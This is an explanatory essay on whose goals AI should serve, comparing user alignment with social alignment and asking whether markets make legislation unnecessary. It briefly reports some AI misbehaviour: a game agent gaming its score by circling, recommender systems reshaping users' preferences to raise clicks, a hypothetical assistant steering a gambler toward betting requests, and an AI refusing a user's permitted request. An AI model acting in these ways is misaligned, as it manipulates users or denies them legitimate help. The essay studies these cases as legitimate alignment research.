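# Aligning AI with individual users, and when market competition makes legislation unnecessary

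## User alignment and social alignment

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals that people want it to pursue. Much of the early work concerned very capable machines that nobody had yet built, but the problem arises for any system that acts on instructions, such as a chatbot, a program that sorts job applications, or an agent that books travel or writes software. Alignment concerns both whether the system does what it should and who decides what it should do. The second question matters because the result rarely affects only the person giving the instructions.

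If an AI system only has to serve its user, competition between companies might be enough to produce good systems. But if it must also avoid harming people who never bought it, customers' choices may do little to protect them, and legislation may be needed.

In *Aligned with Whom*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) call the two standards direct alignment and social alignment. An AI system is directly aligned when its goals fit those of its operator, whether or not it harms other people. It is socially aligned when its goals fit those of society more broadly, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects.

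They illustrate the difference with two invented cases. Ted builds a program to screen résumés. He wants it to be free of racial bias, so he leaves race out of the training data, but the program picks up names, addresses and universities that correlate with race and makes biased hiring decisions. This is a failure of direct alignment, because the program does what Ted was trying to prevent. Mark builds a recommendation system to maximise engagement on a social network. He learns that it is sharply increasing political polarisation, but leaves it running. Because the system does what Mark asked, the failure is one of social rather than direct alignment.

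Other people suffer in both cases, so harm to others does not show which kind of failure has occurred. Korinek and Balwit also describe a variant in which Mark is dismayed by the polarisation. They count this as a failure of direct alignment, even though the software and its effects are the same, because Mark never wanted the polarisation. The remedy in that case is to specify his goal better, but if Mark is indifferent he needs a reason to care, which might come from custom, a tax or a court.

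### Users, deployers, developers and third parties

In these stories, one person makes the system, runs it and wants something from it. Korinek and Balwit adopt the same convention, using "operator" for whoever creates, operates and controls the system, though they acknowledge that these could be different entities. For most commercial AI products, they are different entities. A developer trains the AI model. A deployer, such as an airline or a bank, builds a product on the model and offers it to the public. A user gives the product instructions and receives its output. A third party is anyone else the output affects, like the applicants whom Ted's program turns down.

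When different people hold these roles, alignment with "the operator" is ambiguous. Mark's system suits Mark, who is its developer and deployer, but its users, the people scrolling through it, might well say that it wastes their evenings. "User alignment" is therefore the more exact term for products that companies sell. It means that the system pursues its user's goals, whatever the effect on others. It coincides with direct alignment only where the operator and the user are the same person. Any argument about markets needs this distinction, because the hope is that competition will make developers serve users whose goals differ from their own, and the word "operator" treats developer and user as one.

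Anthropic, an AI developer, makes similar distinctions in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how it intends its Claude models to behave. The document uses "operator" more narrowly than Korinek and Balwit do, to mean roughly the deployer. In one example, the operator is an airline that instructs its customer-service assistant not to discuss the weather. A traveller who asks about the weather wants an answer, but the airline presumably does not want to seem to be predicting delays. Under the constitution, the model should follow the airline's instruction and tell the traveller that it cannot discuss the subject, as a new employee would. The constitution also distinguishes between people whose instructions the model should follow and those whose interests it should only respect. For example, a model that negotiates for someone owes the other side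 honesty and consideration, but does not represent them.

Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, treat alignment as a relation among four parties: the assistant, the user, the developer and society. They consider an assistant misaligned if it disproportionately favours one party at the expense of another. For example, it may help a user to dominate other people, manipulate the user for the developer's benefit, or restrict the user's freedom too much for the sake of a collective goal such as national security. They are less concerned about an assistant whose strong privacy protections please users but deprive the developer of valuable data. Such a product could be well aligned and still fail as a business.

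Some third parties have no commercial relation to the product. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, discusses software that predicts where crime will occur. The software learns from arrest records, which are a better measure of where officers have worked than of crime. It sends more patrols to neighbourhoods that the police already watch heavily, the patrols make more arrests, and the new arrests enter the records. The user is the police department, so the residents cannot switch to a rival product, and LaCroix observes that the communities most affected have the least access to ways of correcting the model.

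### Three steps of delegation

Giving a task to an AI system is a form of delegation, and economists have long studied delegation between people. An employee (the "agent") has goals of his own, and his employer (the "principal") cannot watch everything he does, so the employer designs pay and penalties that give him a reason to do the job well. With AI, the principal can also shape the agent's goals. Korinek and Balwit divide that work into three steps.

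The principal must first identify her own goal, which is hard because people have many goals at once and trade them off without noticing. The dismayed Mark failed at this step because he asked for engagement and forgot that he also cared about the politics of the people he was engaging.

Next she must convey the goal to the system. Suppose Tim, on his way to a party, tells his phone to "call Jon". He means his brother, who is in his contacts as "Jonathan", but the phone calls his boss at 11 p.m. A human assistant would have guessed whom he meant. Korinek and Balwit thought in 2022 that AI systems would probably be unable to resolve such ambiguities by common sense, but language models now handle many requests of this sort without trouble. The difficulty has shifted to longer tasks, where a one-line instruction may have to guide hours of work.

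Finally, the system must carry out the goal. Korinek and Balwit place Ted's résumé screener at this step, which is arguable, because Ted gave the program a set of past decisions with one column missing and never conveyed the goal "be unbiased". They grant that the steps cannot be cleanly separated, and they mention inverse reinforcement learning, which merges identifying and conveying by having the system infer a person's goals from her behaviour.

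The same steps apply to social alignment, except that the goal to identify is no longer a single principal's. The steps also work differently when a company sells the system. The user identifies a goal and types it in, but the deployer may have added instructions she cannot see, and the model's behavior depends largely on training the developer carried out months earlier for its own reasons. A user who words her request perfectly can therefore still get poor service, and she may not find out. LaCroix argues more generally that even a correctly specified objective leaves room for misalignment if the principal cannot observe or verify what the system does.

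### Whose goals the usual definitions leave open

Much writing on alignment does not specify whose goals count. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed in 2018 that an AI is aligned with an operator H if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". This definition concerns motive, so an assistant that buys apples for someone who prefers oranges is still aligned if it was trying to get what that person wanted. The definition also refers to only one person, H, and as Korinek and Balwit point out, H may want something that seriously harms others. Christiano has not always referred to a single person. In a 2021 conversation on the podcast AXRP, he began with an AI that tries to do "what you want it to do", moved within a few sentences to what "we" want, and gave as the typical bad case a system working at cross purposes to humanity.

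At the other end, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that a superintelligent AI should act on the wishes of humankind, or more exactly on "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and were closer to the people we would like to be. "Extrapolated" refers to this correction. If Fred asks for box A because he believes it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, then his volition in Yudkowsky's sense is for box B. "Coherent" refers to the wishes on which people's corrected volitions agree. Strength counts as well as numbers, so a firm preference of 10% of humanity might offset a weak and confused preference of 60%. In *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky later described the proposal as meant for an extremely advanced AI that its makers are extremely confident they can align.

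The two definitions can conflict. Suppose a man asks an AI system for letters that will trick pensioners out of their savings, and the system does its best to write them. The system is aligned in Christiano's sense but almost certainly not in Yudkowsky's, since it is hard to believe that humanity's considered wishes include the fraud. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes harms from the use of AI in scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery as well documented, though it found little systematic data on how common or severe they are. This does not refute Christiano, who wanted to isolate a technical problem, not advise companies on what to sell. But it does mean that whether alignment is good depends on whom the system is aligned with.

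Other definitions of alignment describe machines that share "our" objectives or do what "we" want, and Korinek and Balwit could not tell from several of them whether the pronoun meant all of humanity or a smaller group. Many papers are also vague about what AI should be aligned with. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026) cites a review by Smart and colleagues of 94 papers on value alignment, of which 79% neither defined nor described values and 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them.

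### Preferences, externalities and law

In economics, to prefer outcome A to outcome B is to rank A above B. A utility function represents such a ranking by giving higher-ranked outcomes higher numerical scores. Every utility function implies a set of preferences, but some sets of preferences, including inconsistent ones, fit no utility function. People's choices, stated wishes and considered judgements can also yield different rankings.

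An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone who did not agree to it and is neither compensated nor charged for it. Suppose a sales tool sends messages that earn its user £10 a day but take ten pence worth of attention from each of 200 recipients, who lose £20 in total. A user-aligned tool would send the messages, but a socially aligned tool that counts everyone's pounds equally would not, because the net result is a loss of £10. If the user stood to earn £30, the socially aligned tool would send them too, even though the recipients would still lose £20. Korinek and Balwit stress that social alignment requires weighing externalities, and that the right amount of them is not always zero. Deciding how to weigh them is hard when people disagree. If a company's better AI takes customers from a rival, the rival suffers a large uncompensated loss, but Korinek and Balwit still call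 the AI socially aligned because society's rules permit competition that benefits consumers.

Two kinds of law can address externalities. General law includes contract, negligence, product liability, fraud, competition and consumer protection law, and it applies to every product, including AI. Someone who defrauds pensioners commits fraud even if an AI writes the letters. Legislation here means new statutes or rules written for AI on top of general law. Korinek and Balwit give surveillance as an example of where existing rules may be inadequate. When watching people took a great deal of labour, governments reserved it for a few important targets, so a legal limit on mass surveillance would have been redundant. The limit became necessary because AI greatly reduced the labour needed.

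Korinek and Balwit also say that rules binding people and organisations are enough only if operators comply with society's norms and their AI systems do what the operators intend. Where either condition fails, they favour rules that apply directly to the AI systems, such as a requirement that lending software be unbiased. They add that bias may be easier to establish in an algorithm than in the separate decisions of many loan officers.

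### Three claims that need separate support

Arguments for leaving AI to the market often run together three claims:

1. An AI system should serve its user.
2. Competition between developers will make AI systems serve their users.
3. Therefore no legislation is needed.

The view that an AI should serve its user is a moral claim, and people can dispute it. Gabriel and colleagues, for example, want assistants that are loyal to their users, but not too loyal. The claim that competition will produce such assistants is a prediction about how companies and customers behave, so someone could be fully convinced of the moral claim and still doubt the prediction. Gabriel and colleagues at least partly doubt it. They expect commercial incentives to favour assistants that people like, which may be much less good for them than they seem, and they see a risk that developers will profit from making users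 dependent on one product. This argument is based on incentives, with some support from the record of social media, and better evidence about AI products could overturn it.

Legislation may still be necessary even if the prediction is right and competition gives every user an assistant that does exactly what she wants. A market that serves users well also serves the fraudster well. Mark's social network might please everyone on it while damaging the politics of a country where many people have never used it. Consumers sometimes punish companies for harming strangers, as Korinek and Balwit note, but they have to know about the harm and care enough to act. Bengio and colleagues report that most of what developers do to manage such risks remains voluntary, though a few jurisdictions are beginning to make some practices legal requirements.

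Legislation might also be unnecessary even if competition fails to protect users. Negligence and consumer protection law might protect them instead, or a new statute's burdens might outweigh the harm it prevents. The argument from competition to the conclusion that legislation is unnecessary lacks a premise about everyone other than the user, either that AI systems seldom harm third parties or that general law already gives developers, deployers and users sufficient reason to prevent such harm.

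## What it means to maximise a user's preferences

Even if an AI system affected only its user, "pursue the user's goals" could mean doing what he says, giving him what he usually chooses, or doing what would be best for him. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six possible targets: a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. For most requests, the same response would satisfy all six. Someone who asks for a train time presumably intends to get it, prefers to have it and is better off for having it.

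The targets diverge for a user like Colin, an invented gambler who bets more than he can afford. At one in the morning, having lost £300 since dinner, he asks his AI assistant for three bets on a tennis match in Melbourne. He has made similar requests most nights for six months, although in March he told it that he wanted to stop. He lives alone and the money is his own.

### One request, six targets

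An assistant aligned with Colin's instructions gives him any three bets, even ones that cancel one another out, because he did not ask for good ones. Gabriel compares this literalism to the story of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold. He also mentions an AI agent that learned to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners by going round in circles without finishing the race. An assistant aligned with Colin's intentions would understand that he hopes to win. It would study the odds and the players' form, and tell him if it found nothing worth backing.

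If the assistant aimed at his revealed preferences, meaning what his choices show he prefers, it would give six months of betting more weight than one remark in March. It would supply the tips and might start offering them before he asked, at the hour he is most likely to accept. Gabriel sees some advantages in this target: the data exist, economists have studied the approach thoroughly, and a system can act on it without waiting for instructions. But past choices reveal little about what people prefer in situations they rarely face, such as emergencies.

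Informed preferences are what Colin would want if he knew the relevant facts and reasoned well. He may bet because he believes he can beat the bookmaker. A full record of his losses might change his mind, so an assistant that followed his informed preferences would show him the record and withhold tips. But he may know exactly how much he loses and still want to bet, in which case the assistant would go back to studying the tennis to help him. Gabriel cites David Hume's view that full information and sound reasoning about means are compatible with any end, including a self-destructive one.

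An assistant that served his interests would refuse, because sleep and solvency are good for him whether or not he wants them. It might also offer to block betting sites on his phone. But Gabriel also counts autonomy among a person's interests, so even this assistant would not be clearly justified in locking the user out of his betting account.

Finally, an assistant aligned with values does what it morally ought to do, "as defined by the individual or society". Colin's own values might favour reminding him of what he said in March. A society that treats betting as an adult's own business, but thinks it wrong to push it on addicts, might want the assistant to answer him but never raise the subject itself. Gabriel prefers this target because moral principles can combine the other targets, for instance by letting users direct the system within limits that protect their interests. Since people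 will go on disagreeing about morality, he thinks we need a fair procedure for choosing the principles.

### Why preferences are the usual choice

Most developers rely heavily on preferences to train their models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people pick the better of two answers, a "reward model" learns to predict their picks, and the developer trains the AI to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) traces RLHF and several newer methods to the economic theory of revealed preference.

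One good reason to aim at preferences is that people generally know their own lives better than anyone else does. Colin knows what he earns, which friends he trusts and how he feels the morning after a loss, and the developer knows little or none of this. Another is that any other target requires someone else to decide what is good for him, probably the developer, which he did not elect and which makes money from him. If the developer may withhold tennis tips for his own good, it could withhold a cheesecake recipe for the same reason.

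Preference satisfaction is also the standard measure of welfare in economics. Hausman (2012) observes in *Why Satisfy Preferences?* that mainstream economists judge policies by how well they satisfy people's preferences, though most would grant that freedom, rights and justice matter too. With this measure, economists don't have to decide what makes a life go well, and they can estimate preference satisfaction from what people are willing to pay.

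### Where preferences mislead

The economic measure can fail when people are misinformed. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, point out that false beliefs can lead people to prefer what is worse for them, so welfare and preference satisfaction cannot be the same thing. Romeo chooses death because he believes Juliet is dead, although he could still elope with her. His choice does not show that he prefers death to a life with Juliet. Hausman (2012), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare*, argues that satisfying even informed and rational preferences does not constitute well-being.

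He still thinks preferences matter, and that the best reason to satisfy them is that they are sometimes good evidence of what will benefit people. When they are poor evidence, he sees little reason to satisfy them. The claim that people know their own lives best then becomes a claim about how reliable their preferences are as evidence. *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (2015) objects that somebody still has to show that they are reliable enough. Colin's preferences about shoes seem likely to be reliable, because he has bought shoes before and knows which ones pinched, but his preferences about bets at one in the morning do not.

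People's preferences can also shrink to fit their circumstances. Amartya Sen, whom Gabriel quotes, observed that someone who has had few opportunities and little hope may be more easily reconciled to deprivation than someone from a luckier background. Suppose a woman who has cleaned offices for thirty years, and has never seen a cleaner promoted, asks an assistant to find her another cleaning job. It finds one and she is content, so by the standard of preference satisfaction it has done perfectly. More facts about cleaning jobs would not change her request, but mentioning the supervisors' course at the local college might, and she could easily ignore the suggestion. An assistant can therefore look beyond a person's preferences without overruling her, so the worry about companies deciding what is good for people applies much less to an assistant that adds options than to one that refuses requests.

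Colin's preferences change between noon and one in the morning, and other people's change over decades. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, grant that an assistant can handle some of these changes by aiming at what a person would want if he were better informed. But people's preferences also drift, or change because they deliberately take up a new way of life, and then the later preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones. An assistant that serves only a person's current preferences risks shifting them in ways he would not welcome. Adding up his past, present and future preferences requires weights that nobody knows how to set.

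In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences. To deal with changes in a person's preferences over time, he asks which whole life the person would pick if they could watch each one as a film. *Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?*, a summary of part of the book, objects that the possible lives are too many and too varied for anyone to picture.

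Russell also suggests that a machine might change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. An algorithm that maximises clicks on a social network can show people what they like, but it can also change what they like so that their clicks become more predictable. Russell thinks people with extreme political views are more predictable. If so, the algorithm could get more clicks by pushing users towards extremes. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum called this a bold claim and asked what evidence supported it.

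A Berkeley team that included Russell found that certain recommender systems shift their users' preferences, beliefs and moods, according to CITRIS, a University of California research institute. The team proposed that companies choose algorithms that let users' preferences develop more as they would on their own. The experiments used simulated users, so they show that training can produce this behaviour, but not how often real feeds have done it.

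Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe how a similar incentive could arise in an assistant. Suppose its reward R depends on the current state s and on the context c, such as the task the user has set, and suppose it maximises the total over time:

U = R(s₁, c₁) + R(s₂, c₂) + … + R(s_T, c_T)

If Colin's ratings average 0.9 for betting tips and 0.5 for help with his budget, the assistant's total score is 9 for ten requests for tips and 5 for ten requests for budgeting help. It can therefore score higher by getting Colin to ask for tips. Training that scores each answer separately gives it much less incentive to steer him, but the incentive grows as developers optimise over longer stretches of a relationship.

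*Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that counting satisfied preferences cannot distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that has shaped what they want. This also weakens the argument against letting companies decide what is good for people, because a company whose product changes its users' preferences is already making a similar decision, perhaps without meaning to.

### The critique of preferentism

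Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences would be the wrong foundation for alignment even with good data. They call the dominant approach "preferentist". It treats people as roughly maximising a utility function, holds that being rational means doing so, and defines alignment with a person as satisfying that person's preferences.

Their complaint is easiest to see in the formula that AI researchers most often use to infer preferences from choices. It makes the probability of choosing an option c depend on its expected utility U(c):

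P(c) ∝ exp(β U(c))

The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. When β is zero he chooses at random, and when it is very large he almost always picks the best option. If Colin bets on nine nights out of ten and goes to bed early on the tenth, the ratio of the two probabilities is 9, so β times the difference in utility equals the natural logarithm of 9, or about 2.2. With β set to 1, betting gives him about 2.2 more units of utility than an early night.

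The figure of 2.2 does not show why he bets. Excitement, loneliness and addiction could all produce it, and they call for quite different help. His behaviour does not even show whether he likes betting. Someone with a β of −1, who tends to choose what he likes least, would behave in exactly the same way if he valued an early night 2.2 units more than betting. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that even favouring the simpler explanation does not rule out such perverse explanations.

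People choose for reasons, which they express in concepts such as honesty, beauty and health. Philosophers call these concepts "thick" because they describe a thing as well as praising it. "Preferred" is thin by comparison, because it means only that one option ranks above another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a decision in stages. A person evaluates the options by each of the values at stake, weighs those evaluations against one another as far as she can, and then acts. A system that modelled these stages would be more likely to predict what she would endorse in a situation she had never faced.

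Sometimes a person cannot weigh two options against each other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must choose between staying in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may be unable to say which is better, but that doesn't make them equally good. If they were, an extra £50 a year in the second country would make it the better choice, and it might not. A utility function cannot represent her position, because it assigns each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger. This also happens outside thought experiments. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, describes two experiments by Cettolin and Riedl in which about half the participants made choices that did not fit standard models of rational preference.

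Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that an AI system should follow the norms appropriate to its role. A general-purpose assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant, who doesn't presume to know what a person wants or pretend that a hard choice is easy, and who understands that the person's values can take priority over their latest request. They argue that RLHF already works somewhat like this, because the people who compare answers usually judge which one is more helpful or truthful rather than which one they would like to receive.

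For Colin, a good assistant in this sense would probably mention what he said in March and ask whether he still meant it. If he says "just give me the tips", it is less clear what the assistant should do. Answering would respect his autonomy, while holding back would respect his values, and the ideal of a good assistant does not settle which matters more.

### The preferentist reply

A preferentist can reply that the critics attack a crude version of the view. *Mistakes about Preferences in the Social Sciences* (2011) describes preferences in mainstream economics as comparative evaluations of everything relevant to a choice, and says it is a mistake to treat them as mere tastes or to define them by what people choose. On that reading, Colin's remark in March is evidence of his preferences, possibly better evidence than six months of bets, and a competent preferentist assistant would give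 it weight.

*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) criticises preferentism but also offers two further replies to the alternative that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose. Its criticism is that data about choices cannot distinguish a traveller who prefers Lisbon to Barcelona from one who could not rank them and picked Lisbon arbitrarily. Its first reply is that data about preferences are abundant, whereas the alternatives tend to rely on experts and so are less democratic. Its second is that the norms of a role can themselves produce choices between options that nobody can rank. A good doctor should be both candid and kind, for example, but she has no rule for trading one against the other when she delivers a bad prognosis.

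In a more refined kind of preferentism, some economists set aside choices made under the influence of addiction, and others correct preferences for bias. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that these economists need a view about which conditions distort a choice, and that a ranking of options does not supply one. This seems right. Anyone who trusts Colin's remark in March over his request at one in the morning is judging that a clear head matters, and that judgement does not come from his preferences.

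Whichever target the developer adopts, however, somebody has to define it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in an AI system to negotiate its norms. At present, developers mostly write them, as Anthropic did in its constitution for Claude, so replacing preferences with norms gives companies more of the power that defenders of preferences worried about.

The disagreement matters less for narrow tools. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept a single score for tasks such as buying groceries, planning a trip or solving maths homework, where people readily trade quality against cost or comfort against time. For many of these tasks, preferences are probably good evidence of what benefits people, so Hausman would have little objection either. The hard cases are general assistants that one person uses for years, for all kinds of tasks.

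### Thick models of value

For those cases, Edelman and colleagues propose giving AI systems "thick models of value" instead of preference rankings or written principles. They argue that preference rankings mix values with impulses, social pressure and addiction. Written principles such as "be helpful" can express anything, but they lack the structure to settle what helpfulness requires. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, a model told to be helpful might supply them, refuse, or explain the ideas without the answers, and its developer cannot be sure it will do the same thing next time. A thick model would limit what can count as a value and record how a person's values connect. Edelman and colleagues compare this to a grammar, which constrains the form of sentences without dictating what people say.

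Their main example is moral graph elicitation, a method from Klingefjord and colleagues' *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024). It defines values as criteria people use to make choices, excluding those that are only a means to something else. A language model interviews participants about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Many begin with a verdict or a slogan, and the interviewer asks what they would pay attention to in choosing a response. Someone who began with "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" may end up caring whether the girl can talk to a mentor with more life experience. Participants then judge whether a person who moves from one value to another in that situation becomes wiser. An algorithm uses the graph of these judgements to identify the values that the group considers wisest.

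In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win. That is impressive for a question about abortion, but it measures what people thought of the procedure, which did not include using the winning values to produce or select a model's answers.

A thick model would change how an assistant handles a vague request. Edelman and colleagues imagine a user who says he is interested in "healthy living". An assistant that treats this as a target might try to improve his blood tests, when he cares about vitality and the pleasure of moving around. What they call a value-stewardship agent would find out what he cares about, store it in a form he could inspect and dispute, and check its later plans against it. It might discover that Colin loves following players he has watched for years, and offer to talk about the match without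 the bets.

An ordinary chatbot can also ask a clarifying question, but Edelman and colleagues reply that it cannot tell when it has an adequate answer without some account of what a value is. Under the proposal, an intermediary acting for thousands of users could also replace subscriptions by paying an assistant's maker according to how much the users benefited. This would change what developers compete to provide.

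Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical and have few implementations. They also list as an open question how to tell whether an agent is helping someone think through a decision or subtly manipulating them. The limits on what counts as a value are also less neutral than the comparison with grammar suggests. One version excludes "acquiring wealth" because it is only a means to other things. Some users would disagree, and an assistant built on that version would in effect be correcting them.

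### What people say they want

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) took a more direct approach in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* by reading what people had written on the subject. Their data come from PRISM, a survey of 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers across 75 countries, including census-matched samples from Britain and the United States. Respondents were asked to imagine instructing an AI model how to behave and to describe, in two to five sentences, the characteristics it should and should not have. The answers averaged 40 words.

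One researcher read all the answers and labelled the values in each, using a list adapted from a cross-cultural theory of basic values. For each value, she recorded whether the person wanted it, rejected it or had mixed feelings about it. A second researcher independently labelled a tenth of the answers, and a language model labelled all of them. The two researchers agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.49, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The model's agreement with the main researcher was similar, at 0.51. The exact percentages are therefore somewhat uncertain.

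Truthfulness was the most common request, made by 49% of respondents, followed by helpfulness and friendliness (23%), usefulness (22%) and politeness (22%). But people meant different things by truth. Most only asked for answers that were "factual" or "accurate". Of those who said more, some wanted all sides of a question so that they could make up their own minds, some wanted reliable sources or the consensus of experts, and a smaller group referred to science or peer review. Others wanted the truth even where it was unpopular or politically incorrect. An assistant that always deferred to expert consensus would please some of these people and annoy others.

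Respondents disagreed about guardrails, the rules that make a model refuse or soften certain answers. Of the 162 who mentioned them, 65% wanted them, 23% rejected them and 11% had mixed feelings. Opponents complained of censorship and "watered down" answers. Some of the undecided wanted to be able to override a refusal after a warning. One respondent said an AI model had refused to help them rehearse coming out to a transphobic parent. In a separate category, 21% of respondents asked for protection from danger.

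Some members of the public share Russell's worry about machines that reshape their users. 18% of respondents objected to an AI that tries to influence people or takes sides, making this the most disliked trait in the study. Many wanted the system to lay out the options and let them decide.

These were people's first thoughts, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale caution that someone who did not mention a value may have taken it for granted. They see the results mainly as evidence against training one reward model on everybody's combined choices. The results are a weaker objection to user alignment, since a developer could give each user an assistant that fits that user's idea of truth, a kind of personalisation they suggest.

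Personalisation would not help where a user's choices conflict with what he says he wants. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also checked 50 conversations between PRISM participants and AI models. Twelve contained factual claims, and nine of those twelve had at least one error. The models date from 2023, and current ones are far more capable. In two cases the user compared several answers and preferred the one with the most mistakes. Two cases are weak evidence, but they illustrate how training a system on users' choices could make it less truthful even while half of its users were asking for the truth.

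## How much weight an AI should give to people other than its user

An assistant that understood its user perfectly would still need a way to decide how much weight to give other people. Suppose Nadia asks her assistant to book tables at two restaurants for Saturday so that she can choose between them on the night. She will not cancel the booking she doesn't use. Having the choice is worth £10 to her, and the owner of the restaurant she skips, whom she has never met, loses £15 on the empty table.

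### A weight on other people

A simple way to write the assistant's objective is

U = u(user) + λ × u(others)

Here u(user) is how much the user gains or loses from an action, u(others) is the total for everyone else, and λ (lambda) is the weight on everyone else. The assistant is purely user-aligned when λ is 0, and a pound to the owner matters as much as a pound to Nadia when λ is 1.

The second booking scores 10 − 15λ, which falls below zero once λ exceeds 10/15, or 2/3. An assistant with a λ of 0.5 would make the booking, and one with a λ of 0.8 would refuse. The threshold is the user's gain divided by the other person's loss, so, as with the sales messages, the action is justified even at equal weights if the user gains more than the other person loses.

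The weight also applies to benefits, where it is less appealing. Suppose £10 of Nadia's money would do a stranger £15 worth of good. An assistant with a λ of 0.8 would score the gift at −10 + 12 = 2 and send the money without asking her. Few people would want such an assistant, and even many who would be glad that it refused the double booking would not. Most of us seem to want a high weight on harms the assistant would help to cause and a low weight on favours it could do for strangers, which a single λ cannot represent.

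Several of the misalignments that Gabriel and colleagues describe amount to giving someone's interests the wrong weight. λ is too low if an assistant favours its user too much, and too high if it favours society too much. When an assistant favours its developer at the user's or the public's expense, the objective contains a third term for the developer's own utility. Gabriel and colleagues also include harms that benefit nobody, such as accidents, which no change in λ would prevent. Their test of disproportionate favour does not determine the right value of λ, and they would settle such questions through fair public deliberation.

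### Weighing and fixed limits

The alternative to weighing is to forbid certain actions outright, such as those that violate someone's rights or breach a legal duty, and let the assistant do its best for the user with whatever remains. Korinek and Balwit give the example that a civilian must not program a robot to kill someone. If the robot weighed harms and benefits, a large enough gain to its owner could outweigh a death, whereas a fixed limit forbids the killing regardless of the gain. Korinek and Balwit note that a developer could approximate the limit by assigning such acts large negative values, but it is hard to say how large.

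Fixed limits are also easier to check. Anyone reading a transcript can see whether an assistant gave out a private phone number, but not whether it used a λ of 0.6 or 0.7.

Limits ignore everything not on the list. Nadia's second booking violates nobody's rights in the ordinary sense, so an assistant that relied on limits alone would make it even if the owner stood to lose £150. Limits also don't remove the need to weigh people's interests. Almost every action has some tiny chance of injuring someone, so a rule against causing injury needs a threshold of probability, and choosing that threshold requires weighing those interests. A developer can combine the two methods by setting a few absolute prohibitions and giving other people modest weight in all other cases.

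### Leaving other people to the law

Another proposal is a division of labour. A lawyer represents her client wholeheartedly even when the other side has a good case, while the opposing lawyer, the judge and the law protect everyone else's interests. An AI system could likewise serve only its user, leaving legislatures and courts to decide what users may do to other people.

This is attractive for several reasons. An elected legislature has a better claim than a software company to decide what Nadia owes to restaurants. She can also trust an assistant more if it is not secretly working for someone else. And the assistant often lacks the facts to weigh harms properly, since the restaurant may overbook on purpose to allow for people like her.

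Legal liability can also have the same effect as λ. If Nadia has to pay for the harm she causes, that harm lowers her own utility. Suppose the owner is entitled to the full £15 and will collect it with probability p. The second booking is then worth 10 − 15p to Nadia on average, so a purely user-aligned assistant that accounts for her legal exposure will refuse to make it once p exceeds 2/3, the same threshold as before. Full compensation with probability p is thus equivalent to a λ of p, at least for a risk-neutral user who can afford to pay. With perfect enforcement, a purely user-aligned assistant would treat the owner's losses as if they were Nadia's.

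The division of labour depends first on whether the law covers the harm. Missing a restaurant booking may be a breach of contract, depending on the restaurant's terms. Mark probably broke no law with his polarising social network.

It also depends on enforcement. Few people would sue over £15. Victims may not know that an AI system was involved, and Korinek and Balwit point out that operators can be unaware of the harm themselves and have little reason to find out. They suggest impact assessments for AI systems, modelled on the environmental assessments that governments require for airports and pipelines. Asking for a deposit is a cheaper remedy for restaurants, but it works only because the owner deals directly with Nadia. Her neighbour's AI-written spam interrupts people's evenings, and they have no way to ask him for a deposit.

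Finally, the law has to account for actions that AI makes quick and easy. Booking forty restaurant tables by phone is so tedious that few people would do it, so legislatures haven't needed a rule against it. An AI agent can book forty in a minute. Mass surveillance became a legal problem in the same way, when technology made it easy to watch many people.

The comparison with lawyers also supports pure user alignment less than it seems to. Lawyers are directly bound not to lie to the court or help a client commit fraud, whatever the client wants. The other side usually has a lawyer too. The restaurant owner has nobody representing him, though he may soon have an AI agent that spots people who book two tables. The analogy therefore supports strong loyalty within fixed limits, which fits Korinek and Balwit's case for rules that bind AI systems directly.

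### A simulated society without rules

*Norms for Beneficial A.I.* (Fernandes, Santos and Lopes, 2020), first written in 2019, is an early attempt to model what happens when people choose their own AI systems and nothing protects anyone else. It simulates 500 individuals who meet in pairs. At each meeting, both choose one of four actions, and the combination determines what each gains or loses. Only people with AI see these payoffs accurately, and most kinds of AI in the model can also predict what an opponent without AI will do. Everyone occasionally compares their wealth with someone else's and tends to copy that person if they are richer, but adopting an AI system costs a quarter of what the average person accumulates in a society without AI.

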